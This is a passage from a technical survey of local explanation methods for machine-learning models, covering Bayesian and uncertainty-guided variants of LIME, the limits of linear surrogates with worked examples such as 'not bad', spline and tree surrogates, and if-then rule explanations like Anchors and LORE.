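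This is a fair defence of using priors, but it doesn't justify judging them by stability. Kendall's W can rise with λ whether the prior is right or wrong, and the user often chooses λ. Priors taken from similar inputs are especially risky when the input is an exception. In the mutagenicity example, explanations of other compounds would have suggested a positive coefficient for epoxides, which is wrong for steroids. It therefore makes sense to show the coefficients with and without the prior. If they differ a lot, more samples will reduce the prior's influence and show which set was closer to the limit explanation.

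### Letting uncertainty choose the samples

A program that knows where it is uncertain can also spend its queries there. BayesLIME's version, focused sampling, generates a pool of candidate masks and computes how uncertain the surrogate's prediction is for each one:

variance of the prediction ∝ (1 + z′ᵀVz′) · s²,

where s² measures the surrogate's overall error. It then queries the black box on a batch drawn mainly from the most uncertain candidates, refits the surrogate, and repeats.

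On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, the error score settled within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling. The saving was smaller for the coefficients, which came within a distance of 0.1 of a 10,000-sample explanation after 300 queries, while random sampling needed at least 450.

Slack and colleagues also report that their methods were on average 53% more stable than LIME and KernelSHAP. They measured stability by how much explanations changed after small changes to the input, rather than by agreement between repeated runs. BayesLIME's coefficients equal LIME's on the same samples, so the gain must come from how it chose the samples, not from the intervals.

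Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, replaced the linear surrogate with a Gaussian process, a flexible model whose uncertainty is small near the inputs it was fitted to and grows with distance from them. To choose the next input, their method, UnRAvEL, adds the Gaussian process's uncertainty at a candidate point to a penalty for that point's distance from the original input. The penalty includes some random variation that shrinks as sampling continues. UnRAvEL measures a feature's importance by how far the feature has to move before the Gaussian process's output changes noticeably.

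They ran each method 50 times on ten inputs from each of five tables, with 100 samples per run. They then compared the lists of the top five features by Jaccard distance, where 0 means identical lists. On the three classification tables, UnRAvEL scored between 0.15 and 0.30, and LIME between 0.52 and 0.83. On the two regression tables, a simpler linear version of UnRAvEL did best, and on one of them the standard version was slightly worse than LIME.

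A later comparison contradicts much of this. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, which appeared in March 2026 and shares an author with the UnRAvEL paper, introduces a method called EAGLE. It criticises focused sampling for ignoring how close a candidate is to the input, and chooses the candidate with the largest value of

πₓ(z) · z′ᵀVz′.

Suppose a distant candidate has a weight of 0.2 and an uncertainty z′ᵀVz′ of 0.5, and a nearby one has a weight of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Focused sampling favours the distant candidate. EAGLE multiplies weight by uncertainty, which gives 0.10 for the distant candidate and 0.18 for the nearby one, so it queries the nearby one. In the Bayesian linear model, this choice reduces the joint uncertainty about all the coefficients as much as any single query can.

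The next table gives the average Jaccard index between the top-five lists from repeated runs, where 1 means the lists are identical. It covers 50 inputs per dataset, with 500 queries per explanation.

| Method | COMPAS | German credit | Adult income | Telescope data | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BayLIME | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
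| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

EAGLE was more stable than the other four everywhere, but a method with a decision-tree surrogate beat it on COMPAS and GLIME beat it on photographs. BayLIME and BayesLIME were about as stable as LIME. UnRAvEL was far less stable than LIME, although it had looked much better than LIME in 2021. The two papers used different classifiers and numbers of samples, so the ranking may depend heavily on the set-up. DLIME scored only between 0.12 and 0.41, which is puzzling because its repeated runs should agree perfectly.

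EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reach the certainty that BayesLIME reached after 500. This measure of certainty depends on the masks and their weights but not on the black box's outputs, and it is close to what EAGLE was designed to maximise. It also rises when the user strengthens the prior, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate explanation. The paper's guarantees about accuracy assume that the black box is linear apart from random noise.

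Choosing samples carefully takes longer than drawing them at random. On COMPAS, LIME took about 0.11 seconds for 500 queries, while EAGLE took 8.2 seconds, BayesLIME 14.6 and UnRAvEL 102. At that speed, LIME could draw about 37,000 samples in the time EAGLE needs for 500, which would reduce LIME's sampling error to about a ninth. For a fast model, plain random sampling is probably the better choice. If each query takes a tenth of a second, however, EAGLE saves 11 to 19 seconds of query time over BayesLIME, and the saving in queries may matter more if the model's owner charges for each one.

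### Agreement between rankings

Many readers care more about the order of the components than the exact coefficients. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) measures uncertainty about the order directly. It uses the bootstrap, which draws many new sets at random from the existing perturbed samples, allowing repeats. Each set produces a surrogate and a ranking of the same components, and the method treats the rankings as if they came from different judges.

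Each component's mean rank measures its importance, and its ordinal consensus measures how far the judges agree on its rank. A consensus of 1 means that they all gave it the same rank, and about 0.5 means that its ranks were spread evenly. A value near 0 means that half the judges ranked it first and half ranked it last. The mean rank would put such a component in the middle, where no judge had put it. Kendall's W summarises agreement over all the components.

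Schulz and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on a small photograph divided into eight patches. One patch was clearly the most important and another the least, but the order of the other six was uncertain. Using more perturbed samples to fit each surrogate raised agreement among the surrogates. Adding more surrogates made the measurement of agreement steadier but did not raise agreement itself.

They also considered a source of uncertainty that BayesLIME leaves out. Their black box was a group of five networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. When they kept the perturbed samples fixed and took each score from a randomly chosen network, the coefficients varied again. This variation reflects disagreement between the networks, which more samples would not remove. Measuring it requires separate access to each network.

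Rankings leave out the sizes of the coefficients, so when two components are nearly tied, the consensus falls even though their order hardly matters. Credible intervals would show that the two are nearly tied.

### Choices the interval does not include

Schulz and colleagues list the details of the procedure and the type of surrogate as sources of uncertainty, but hold both fixed. A BayesLIME credible interval is likewise calculated for one set of components, one neighbourhood and one kernel width. It covers the error from drawing too few samples under those settings, and a different setting can give an answer well outside the interval.

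The linear image model with two patches is an extreme case. A linear surrogate fits that black box exactly, so with many samples the error term is close to zero and the intervals have almost no width. Yet patch B's coefficient is negative with a grey fill and positive with a black one, so the two intervals would lie on opposite sides of zero.

Explanations of tabular data have the same problem with the number of bins and the kernel width. More samples would narrow the interval around each setting's coefficient but would not bring the coefficients from different settings closer together.

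Repeating the explanation with a few defensible settings and showing each result with its own interval is more informative than also putting a prior on the settings and averaging over them. There is no obvious way to decide how probable grey is compared with black, and averaging patch B's two coefficients would hide the most useful finding, that the sign depends on the fill.

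## What can a linear surrogate not represent?

A linear surrogate can fit a black box exactly only when the black box is additive, meaning that each component always shifts the score by the same amount. Many black boxes are not additive, and drawing more samples cannot improve on the best linear fit.

### What "bad" does in "not bad"

Suppose that a review says "not bad" and the black box scores its four possible copies as follows.

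| Words left | Black box |
|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| none | 0.5 |

On its own, "bad" lowers the score by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1. Next to "not", it raises the score by 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.8. The surrogate has only one coefficient for "bad", so least squares averages the two effects. If each removed word multiplies a copy's weight by q, the coefficient is

1/(1 + q) · (+0.4) + q/(1 + q) · (−0.4).

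The kernel therefore decides how much each effect counts.

| q | "bad" | "not" | Surrogate's score, both words | Surrogate's score, no words | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0 | +0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | +0.43 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | +0.33 | +0.63 | 0.79 | −0.16 | 0.90 |
| close to 0 | +0.40 | +0.70 | 0.80 | −0.30 | close to 1 |

If all samples are weighted equally, a reader would conclude that "bad" makes no difference, although deleting it halves the score. With a very narrow kernel, the coefficient of +0.40 correctly predicts the effect of deleting "bad", but a reader could also infer that the black box treats the word as praise, when "bad" alone lowers the score to 0.1. A linear surrogate cannot represent both effects because it gives each word a single coefficient.

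The last two rows also give the empty review a negative probability. In *LIMETREE*, Sokol and Flach (2025) warn that such outputs may confuse readers, who expect probabilities between 0 and 1.

KernelSHAP has the same problem. It assigns +0.30 to "not" and zero to "bad", with a constant of 0.50. Because these add up to 0.80, the surrogate matches the black box exactly on the full review, but it still doesn't show how "bad" affects the prediction.

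One more term solves the problem:

f = 0.5 − 0.1·(not) − 0.4·(bad) + 0.8·(not)·(bad).

The last term, called an interaction, applies only when both words are present. This formula fits all four copies whatever their weights, but its largest coefficient, 0.8, belongs to the pair of words rather than to either one.

### Three measures of local fidelity

Researchers measure local fidelity in several ways, and each result depends on the neighbourhood they use for scoring.

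The LIME package returns weighted R² as its measure of fit. In the example, weighted R² rises from 0.36 to 0.90 as q falls from 1 to 0.1, mainly because the empty review, where the narrow surrogate is most wrong, then gets very little weight. The next table scores two of the surrogates on each other's neighbourhoods.

| Surrogate fitted with | R² with equal weights | R² with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
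| Equal weights | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| q = 0.1 | −0.78 | 0.90 |

A negative R² means the surrogate does worse than a constant equal to the average score. Each surrogate fits better than the other on its own neighbourhood, so comparing the 0.36 with the 0.90 would not show which describes the black box better.

Tan and colleagues report R² values for three explanations of one photograph, apparently 0.00 for LIME, 0.99 for GLIME-Binomial and 0.56 for GLIME-Gauss. The methods draw different samples, and at the kernel width used, GLIME-Binomial's formula produces copies almost identical to the photograph, so its 0.99 is weak evidence that its explanation is better.

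A second measure is the anchoring gap, which is the surrogate's error at the input alone, the smallest possible neighbourhood. If the model returns 0.8 for "not bad", a surrogate that returns 0.8 for every perturbed copy has no anchoring gap, but it doesn't show how either word affects the score.

The third measure is agreement between the surrogate and the black box on fresh samples, meaning samples not used to fit the surrogate. For scores, researchers often use the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' scores. For classes, they count how often the two models agree. Fresh samples prevent a surrogate from scoring well just by fitting the noise in its own data, but researchers still have to choose where to draw them.

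A surrogate can also have a low RMSE and a low R² on the same samples. If the black box's scores vary between 0.70 and 0.72 without any linear pattern, R² is about zero, although a constant prediction of 0.71 is never wrong by more than 0.01. A low RMSE may therefore mean only that the black box's scores varied little.

### Why an error remains at the input

In their 2020 analysis of LIME with distance-based weights, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the surrogate's error at the input generally stays above zero, however many samples LIME draws. This holds even for a linear black box. With slopes aⱼ, the surrogate's score at the input approaches

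f(μ̃) − Σ aⱼθⱼ/αⱼ.

Here μ̃ is the centre of the weighted samples, and αⱼ is the share of their weight in the input's bin for column j. The term θⱼ is proportional to the difference between the weighted bell curve's heights at the bin's two edges.

The formula has a simple meaning. For each column, μ̃ⱼ − θⱼ/αⱼ is the weighted average mⱼ of the samples inside the input's bin. The surrogate's score is therefore the black box's score at the average point of the input's box, and the error is

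Σ aⱼ(mⱼ − xⱼ).

It vanishes only if the input lies at those averages or if the errors in different columns cancel.

For example, in a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an input value of 0.5 falls in the quartile bin from 0 to 0.67. At ν = 1, the weighted average in this bin is 0.33, so with a slope of 10 the surrogate's score is about 1.7 too low. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on the black box f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the errors clustered around the non-zero value that their formula predicts.

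Narrowing the kernel moves the weighted average towards the input and reduces the error, but a very narrow kernel again leaves the surrogate little more than a constant. With the package's own weights, which depend only on the number of mismatched bins, the average in the bin is 0.32 at every kernel width, and the surrogate's score stays about 1.8 too low.

Garreau and von Luxburg treat the error as a hint about how reliable the explanation is. A large error deserves attention because it means the surrogate's score differs from the one the applicant received. KernelSHAP's perfect match on "not bad" shows that a small error is less informative.

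### Thresholds, saturation and stand-ins

A linear surrogate also fails in another way on the earlier bank model, which accepts everyone who earns more than 30,000. Suppose a program explains the rejection of an applicant who earns 20,000 by drawing incomes uniformly within some distance of 20,000 and fitting a straight line to the raw values.

| Distance sampled on either side | Slope per extra 1,000 |
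|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 0.028 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 |

According to the second row, a raise of 9,000 would increase the score by 0.25, but the black box's score would not change. A further raise of 2,000 would turn the rejection into an acceptance. The slope can show that income matters within the sampled range, but not where the cut-off is.

Saturation occurs when one piece of evidence is enough and a second adds nothing. Suppose one image patch shows a dog's head and another shows its body. The black box returns 0.9 if either is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. If all four combinations of visible and hidden patches are weighted equally, the surrogate gives each patch a coefficient of +0.40, although hiding only one leaves the black box's score at 0.9, and it predicts 1.10 for the whole picture. As the kernel narrows, both coefficients approach zero, which is correct for single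 deletions but makes both patches look irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had criticised earlier methods for this result.

When features are correlated, a surrogate can give weight to a column that the black box never uses. In the example of age and years in work, the two columns shared the weight, but an unused column can also take all of it. Suppose that the black box returns 1 only for customers with both a high income and a long employment record. The bank gives exactly these customers a premium card, which is recorded in a column that the black box ignores. On realistic samples, a linear surrogate fits perfectly, with an R² of 1 and no error at the input, by giving the card a weight of +1 and the other two columns zero. C-LIME's guarantee that unused columns get zero weight does not apply, because it requires normally distributed samples and these columns contain only yes or no.

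A different type of surrogate wouldn't help here either. Sokol and Flach point out that decision trees do not assume independent features, but a tree could fit these samples perfectly with a single split on the card. The program would have to test combinations that the bank never sees, such as a cardholder with a low income.

### Two models with the same outputs

The premium-card surrogate matches the black box perfectly on realistic customers but is still wrong about which features the black box uses. Even a surrogate that uses the right features may not describe how the model works. One classifier might score "not bad" by looking up the phrase in a list, and another might reverse the effect of any word that follows "not". If they return the same four scores, every method that relies only on those scores gives them the same explanation. A developer who wants to know how the model scores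 "not terrible" has to know which classifier it is or test that phrase too.

Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. They treat attribution as the narrower task of dividing one prediction among the features. They also distinguish attribution from the causal effect of changing a feature, and say that most methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution.

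In LIME, a feature's effect on the model's prediction can differ from its effect in the world. If a program changes only the income on a loan application and the score rises, the change in income caused the rise, but this doesn't show that a raise would make the applicant more likely to repay. A surrogate's good fit to the model is no evidence about repayment either, and it is only indirect evidence about which features the model uses. Researchers can test more directly whether LIME identifies those features by applying it to models whose features they already know.

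### Checking the coefficients with a few queries

The easiest response to a poor fit is to report it. A reader who saw an R² of 0.36 for "not bad" would know that the surrogate fits poorly, but not which coefficient is misleading.

The user can check the surrogate with a few more queries to the black box, removing each component in the explanation on its own and comparing the change in the score with that component's coefficient. When "bad" is removed, the equal-weights surrogate predicts no change, but the black box's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

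Removing two components at a time shows whether they interact near the input:

f(everything) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(without both).

For "not bad", this gives 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.8, the same interaction as before. With ten components there are 45 pairs, so the original, the single deletions and the pairs need 56 queries, a small addition to LIME's default 5,000. Testing pairs would miss interactions that appear only when three or more components are removed, as with three patches that are each sufficient alone.

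### Does a smaller region help?

Another response is to make the region smaller, since a straight line fits a smooth curve better over a short stretch, as the OptiLIME tests showed. Results in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) allow us to check this on real tabular data. They compared LIME with two methods that draw samples directly from a ball around the input instead of reweighting distant ones. LEMON fits a linear surrogate, and their own HF-LIME fits a non-linear one.

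They explained three types of classifier on five datasets at six kernel widths, and measured RMSE on 50,000 fresh samples. The next table gives part of their results for the Wine dataset, which has 13 columns. LIME's default width for 13 columns is 2.7.

| Width | Naive Bayes: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME | Random forest: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
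| 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.118 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 | 0.258 | 0.224 | 0.188 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 | 0.652 | 0.303 | 0.245 | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| 4.0 | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.226 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.065 |

For a smooth black box, the error of the best linear fit should fall with the square of the width. LEMON's errors on naive Bayes, a classifier with smooth scores, follow this rule closely at small widths. Reducing the width from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the error from 0.026 to 0.003, or about ninefold. On the random forest, the same change cut the error less than threefold. A forest's scores change in jumps, which do not become more linear as the width shrinks.

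LIME's RMSE reached 0.848 at large widths. This needs a different explanation, because a constant guess of 0.5 could never have an RMSE above 0.5 on probabilities. The likely cause is the scoring region. If the columns are in standard units, the scoring samples at a width of 4 spread four standard deviations around the input in every column, while LIME's own samples spread only about one around the average wine. LIME's surrogate then has to extrapolate far beyond the samples it was fitted to. Shrestha and colleagues drew the scoring samples by the same scheme that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, which favours both over LIME.

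A small error at a large width can be misleading too. On the breast-cancer data at LIME's default width, LEMON's error for naive Bayes was 0.001. The classifier probably returned nearly the same score for every sample in that region, so a surrogate with coefficients close to zero would have fit them well.

The local region also has no obvious size. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues argue in *MASALA* that defining a region that captures the important behaviour is difficult, and that a single size for all inputs is inadequate.

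### Splines

A third response is to change the surrogate, since LIME's formula does not require a linear one. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) mentions trees and rule lists, and some later methods use curves.

HF-LIME uses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which build a bent line out of hinge functions. The hinge (x − t)₊ is zero up to a point t and then rises in a straight line. For the bank's model, with income in thousands, a spline could use

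0.5·(x − 29)₊ − 0.5·(x − 31)₊.

This function is 0 up to 29,000, rises to 1 at 31,000 and stays there, so a reader who understands the notation can find the approximate cut-off. Multiplying hinges from different columns adds interactions.

Shrestha and colleagues report that, across all their tests, HF-LIME's RMSE was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. The comparison with LEMON is the better measure of the spline's value, because HF-LIME and LEMON draw samples in the same way. LEMON's RMSE was 47% lower than LIME's even with a linear surrogate. On the Wine data, the spline made little difference to the error on naive Bayes at small widths, but it reduced the error on the random forest by about half or more at every width in the table.

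The paper says that HF-LIME had the lowest error in every setting, but its results include exceptions. For a neural network on the breast-cancer data at the default width, for example, LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

Shrestha and colleagues also say that MARS is about as interpretable as linear regression, but they cite no evidence and did not test it on readers. To shorten the explanation, HF-LIME treats each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combines the contributions for the same feature, which could mislead readers even when the surrogate is accurate. For example, a straight line with a slope of 1 can be written as (x)₊ − (−x)₊, with coefficients of +1 and −1. If the program adds them, the feature gets an importance of zero despite its steady effect, and if it adds their absolute values, the feature gets 2 and the direction of the effect is lost.

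Hung and Lee (2024) also use MARS in *BMB-LIME*, but they fit it to many random resamples and combine the results to make the explanation more stable. They report better fidelity and stability than their baselines. Their abstract describes the gain in adjusted R² as "statistically significant by at least 80.5 percent", which confuses the size of an improvement with the evidence for it. Combining many splines also leaves no single short formula to show.

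### Quadratic surrogates and trees

A quadratic surrogate can add squares and products to the linear terms, so it could represent "not bad" exactly, but it makes the explanation longer. With ten numerical columns, a full quadratic model has ten linear terms, ten squares and 45 products. With masks, the squares are redundant because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but that still leaves 55 terms.

Bramhall, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *QLIME*, tested quadratic surrogates on a model that predicts whether a staffing company's candidates will be placed successfully. The mean squared error improved by 3.8% and 2.9%. They present this as a proof of concept. Gains of that size seem too small to justify a much longer explanation, but the results don't rule out larger gains on a black box with strong interactions.

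Decision trees represent interactions by testing one component after another. For "not bad", a tree first tests for "not" and then for "bad", and its four leaves hold the four scores. A tree can represent the dog example with three leaves and the bank's threshold with two. Each leaf predicts an average of the black box's outputs, so a tree for one class never returns a negative probability.

LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class. If a class has a probability of 0.45, its explanation does not show whether one other class has 0.50 or several share the rest. Explanations of different classes may also seem to conflict. Sokol and Flach's method, LIMETREE, fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once, so every leaf gives a probability for each of them. A reader can compare two paths through the tree to find a change that would alter the prediction.

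The program adds splits until the loss falls to a level the user has set. Sokol and Flach say that even shallow trees can match the black box completely under certain conditions. If each mask produces exactly one altered input, as with words or colour-filled patches, a tree with a separate leaf for every mask will always match the black box, though with *d* components it may need 2^d leaves. Their guarantees for smaller trees mainly concern one mask per leaf, the one that removes the fewest components. On binned tables, where one mask can produce different scores, a complete match may be impossible.

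Trees are also inefficient where linear models do well. If each of ten words adds 0.05 to the score, a linear surrogate needs ten coefficients and a constant. A tree needs 1,024 leaves to represent the same function exactly, because every path must test all ten words. Sokol and Flach measure a tree's complexity by its depth or its number of leaves, and the better measure depends on how the reader will use the tree. A reader who follows a single path needs the tree to be shallow, while one who studies the whole diagram also needs it to have few leaves.

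Some non-linear surrogates are no easier for a person to read than many black boxes. Sig-LIME, for example, uses a random forest, as Knab and colleagues describe. LORE uses a decision tree but shows the reader an if-then rule taken from it. Knab and colleagues also found that about half of the LIME variants they surveyed had no available code and that many papers compared their method only with standard LIME, so it is hard to say which non-linear surrogate works best.

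### Choosing complexity, fidelity and region together

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-way trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and the size of the region it covers. In a smaller region, a surrogate of the same complexity can match the black box better, or a simpler one can match it equally well. But an accurate, simple surrogate for a tiny region is of little use, because it applies to almost no other inputs. If two surrogates are equally simple and accurate, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one that covers the larger region.

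The sign of a linear surrogate's coefficient can depend on the size of the neighborhood used to fit it. Researchers tested this on a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents. Around one input, they drew 2,000 points from circles of different sizes and fitted a linear classifier to each set. The first feature had a positive coefficient in the largest circle. In the smaller circles, its coefficient was negative and the surrogate matched the network better. The results hardly changed between the two smallest circles.

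To separate this effect from sampling noise, they fitted 500 surrogates at each of many radii, using 200 points per surrogate. As the radius grew, the average coefficient still changed sign and accuracy generally fell.

Other surrogates showed a similar pattern. On ring-shaped data, trees without a depth limit stayed accurate and became smaller as the region shrank. On a diabetes dataset, lasso surrogates were generally more accurate in smaller regions, and the strongly penalised ones needed fewer features. Most of these tests used two features, so it was easy to fill a circle with samples. Poyiadzi and colleagues expect tables with many columns to need far more samples.

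They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of regions and showing how their accuracy and coefficients change. A loan officer could then see that a coefficient stays negative up to a certain distance and becomes positive beyond it, which is more useful than either sign alone.

For "not bad", however, even the full range would not show the −0.4 that "bad" has on its own. Every linear surrogate in the series averages that effect with the word's effect in "not bad", which gets at least as much weight. The coefficient of "bad" therefore stays between 0 and +0.40, as long as copies closer to the review count at least as much as distant ones. An interaction term or a second split in a tree would show the negative effect.

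## Do if-then rules explain a prediction better?

With equal weights, the linear surrogate for "not bad" gives "not" a coefficient of +0.30. A reader might then expect "not" to make the review "not good" more positive too, although it probably makes that review negative. The explanation doesn't show which reviews the coefficient applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 and raised this complaint about it the same year in *Nothing Else Matters*.

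One example is a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. LIME's chart for one low earner was informative about that person, but a reader could not tell who else it described. An if-then rule makes clear whom it covers. If someone has no education beyond high school, the model almost always predicts a low income, whatever the rest of the record contains. Such a rule is called an anchor because it holds the prediction in place while everything else varies.

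### What counts as an anchor

The full method followed two years later, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. A rule A is a list of conditions that all hold for the input x, such as the presence of the word "bad" or an income in the lowest quarter. Its precision is the share of perturbed samples satisfying the rule that get the same predicted class as the input:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ).

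Its coverage is the share of all perturbed samples that satisfy the rule:

cov(A) = P( z satisfies A ).

Here f returns a class, such as "positive", rather than a score. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Since a program can only estimate precision from samples, the working requirement is

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the program must establish with 95% confidence that the rule keeps the prediction at least 95% of the time. If several rules pass, it chooses the one with the greatest coverage.

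In the earlier example, the black box scored the four copies of "not bad" at 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose it labels a review positive only if the score is above 0.5, and that the sampler keeps each word half the time.

| Words the rule requires | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 100% |
| "not" | 50% | 50% |
| "bad" | 50% | 50% |
| "not" and "bad" | 100% | 25% |

Only the last rule is an anchor. It describes the positive prediction exactly, and the reader knows it doesn't apply when either word is missing. However, it doesn't describe what the model predicts in that case.

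An anchor is a sufficient condition for a prediction, but other conditions may also be sufficient. One anchor in the 2018 article came from a model of re-arrest after prison. If a person was male, black and unmarried, had one to five priors, and had committed a crime that was not against property, the model predicted re-arrest. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. The rule is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model would treat a white man with the same record differently. Changing the race in the input and querying the model again would test this.

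### How the search works

A table with 12 columns allows 4,095 different rules for one input, and a review with 20 words allows more than a million. The program therefore builds rules one condition at a time:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. It makes a list of candidates by adding each available condition.
3. It draws perturbed samples that satisfy each candidate and estimates the candidate's precision.
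4. It keeps the ten most precise candidates and checks which of them pass the threshold.
5. It extends those ten in the same way, dropping any rule whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor so far. When no candidates remain, it returns that anchor.

Beam search, which here keeps ten rules, protects the program from a bad first choice. Suppose a black box calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "fun" and at least two of four other words of praise. The review has all seven words, and the sampler again keeps each one half the time. "Fun" alone has a precision of 77% and "not" alone has 67%, so a search that kept only the best rule would begin with "fun". It would then have to add two words of praise to pass the threshold, and the resulting rule would cover 12.5% of samples. A search that also kept "not" would find the rule requiring both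 "not" and "bad", which covers 25%.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat choosing among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, which avoids wasting queries on rules that are clearly imprecise. In this problem, a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull is one query to the black box with a sample that satisfies the rule. The pull wins if the prediction stays the same.

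The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate rule's precision. It repeatedly samples the leader, which is the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and the other candidate whose interval has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lower bound. For example, if the leader's lower bound is 0.70 and no other candidate's upper bound exceeds 0.78, the algorithm selects the leader. The beam search uses a version that selects the ten best candidates.

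### How many samples does one rule need?

Hoeffding's inequality, which the 2016 version used, gives a simple answer. If a program estimates a rule's precision from n independent samples, the chance that the estimate is too high by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²).

For t = 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, this requires

n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.00/0.005, or about 600.

So if all 600 samples keep the prediction, the program can be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 95%.

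The 2018 version uses a tighter bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probabilities. This bound accounts for how an estimate varies less when the true share is close to 0% or 100%. In its simplest form, it requires only 59 samples if they all keep the prediction, but about 2,700 if 96% do, because 96% is so close to the threshold. The search requires somewhat more because its intervals must hold for several candidates at once.

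A program that checked every rule would be far too slow. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, proved that the estimates for all rules on a text of b words are within t of the truth with probability at least

1 − 2^(b+1) · exp(−2nt²).

For 20 words and the same error and confidence, n is about 3,500. Drawing that many samples for each of a million rules would take billions of queries.

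### Can people use the rules?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors with simulated users on three tabular datasets and three types of model. Each simulated user applied the explanation of one input to predict the model's output on new inputs. Where an anchor applied, the user was right 93% to 99.7% of the time. A user who applied LIME's surrogate to every input was right 66% to 81% of the time.

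That comparison disadvantages LIME, whose surrogate is not meant for every input. The 2018 article therefore simulated a second LIME user, who predicted only when the surrogate's score passed a threshold. It tuned the threshold on the test data to make both methods equally precise, which a real user could not do. LIME then covered more inputs than anchors in five of the nine comparisons and fewer in the other four. The 2016 simulations had favoured anchors at every level of coverage, but their LIME user relied on distance from the original input, which the 2018 article found worked worse than the score.

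The study with real people tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and re-arrest models, they looked at ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. Before and after each explanation, they predicted the model's output for ten random cases and could answer "I don't know". Each participant used LIME for one model and anchors for the other. They also predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about each of two pictures, before and after seeing explanations.

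The next table shows how often participants gave a prediction and how often those predictions were right, after one explanation.

| Task | Right: none | Right: LIME | Right: anchors | Answered: none | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% | 68% | 100% | 80% | 89% | 43% |
| Re-arrest | 83% | 98% | 98% | 64% | 55% | 25% |
| First picture | 62% | 58% | 93% | 40% | 72% | 32% |
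| Second picture | 68% | 76% | 99% | 31% | 54% | 27% |

Participants made few mistakes with anchors and took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 to 29 seconds with LIME. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

But anchor users also answered far fewer questions. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives a rough estimate of how many cases each group predicted correctly overall. On the income task, LIME users predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while anchor users predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. LIME users gave more correct answers on all four tasks. After a second explanation of the income model, LIME users were right in about 71% of all cases and anchor users in 54%, and each group was wrong in about 8%. After a second explanation of the re-arrest model, however, LIME users were wrong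 in 17% of cases and anchor users in only 2%.

Rules are therefore the better choice when a confident mistake is much worse than an "I don't know". Someone who wants a rough idea of the model's behaviour on most inputs may learn more from LIME. The study measured only how well people predict the model's output, which is what anchors were designed for. Participants did not have to find a fault in the model or change a decision.

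### LORE adds the rules for the opposite decision

An anchor explains why an applicant was rejected, but not what would have led to acceptance. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues designed LORE to explain both for tabular data. LORE generates samples around the input, fits a decision tree to the black box's decisions on them, and extracts rules from the tree.

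It produces the samples with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 500 identical copies of the input and then, for ten generations, swaps values between copies, replaces some values at random, and favours the copies with the highest fitness:

fitness(z) = [z has the wanted class] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z is identical to x].

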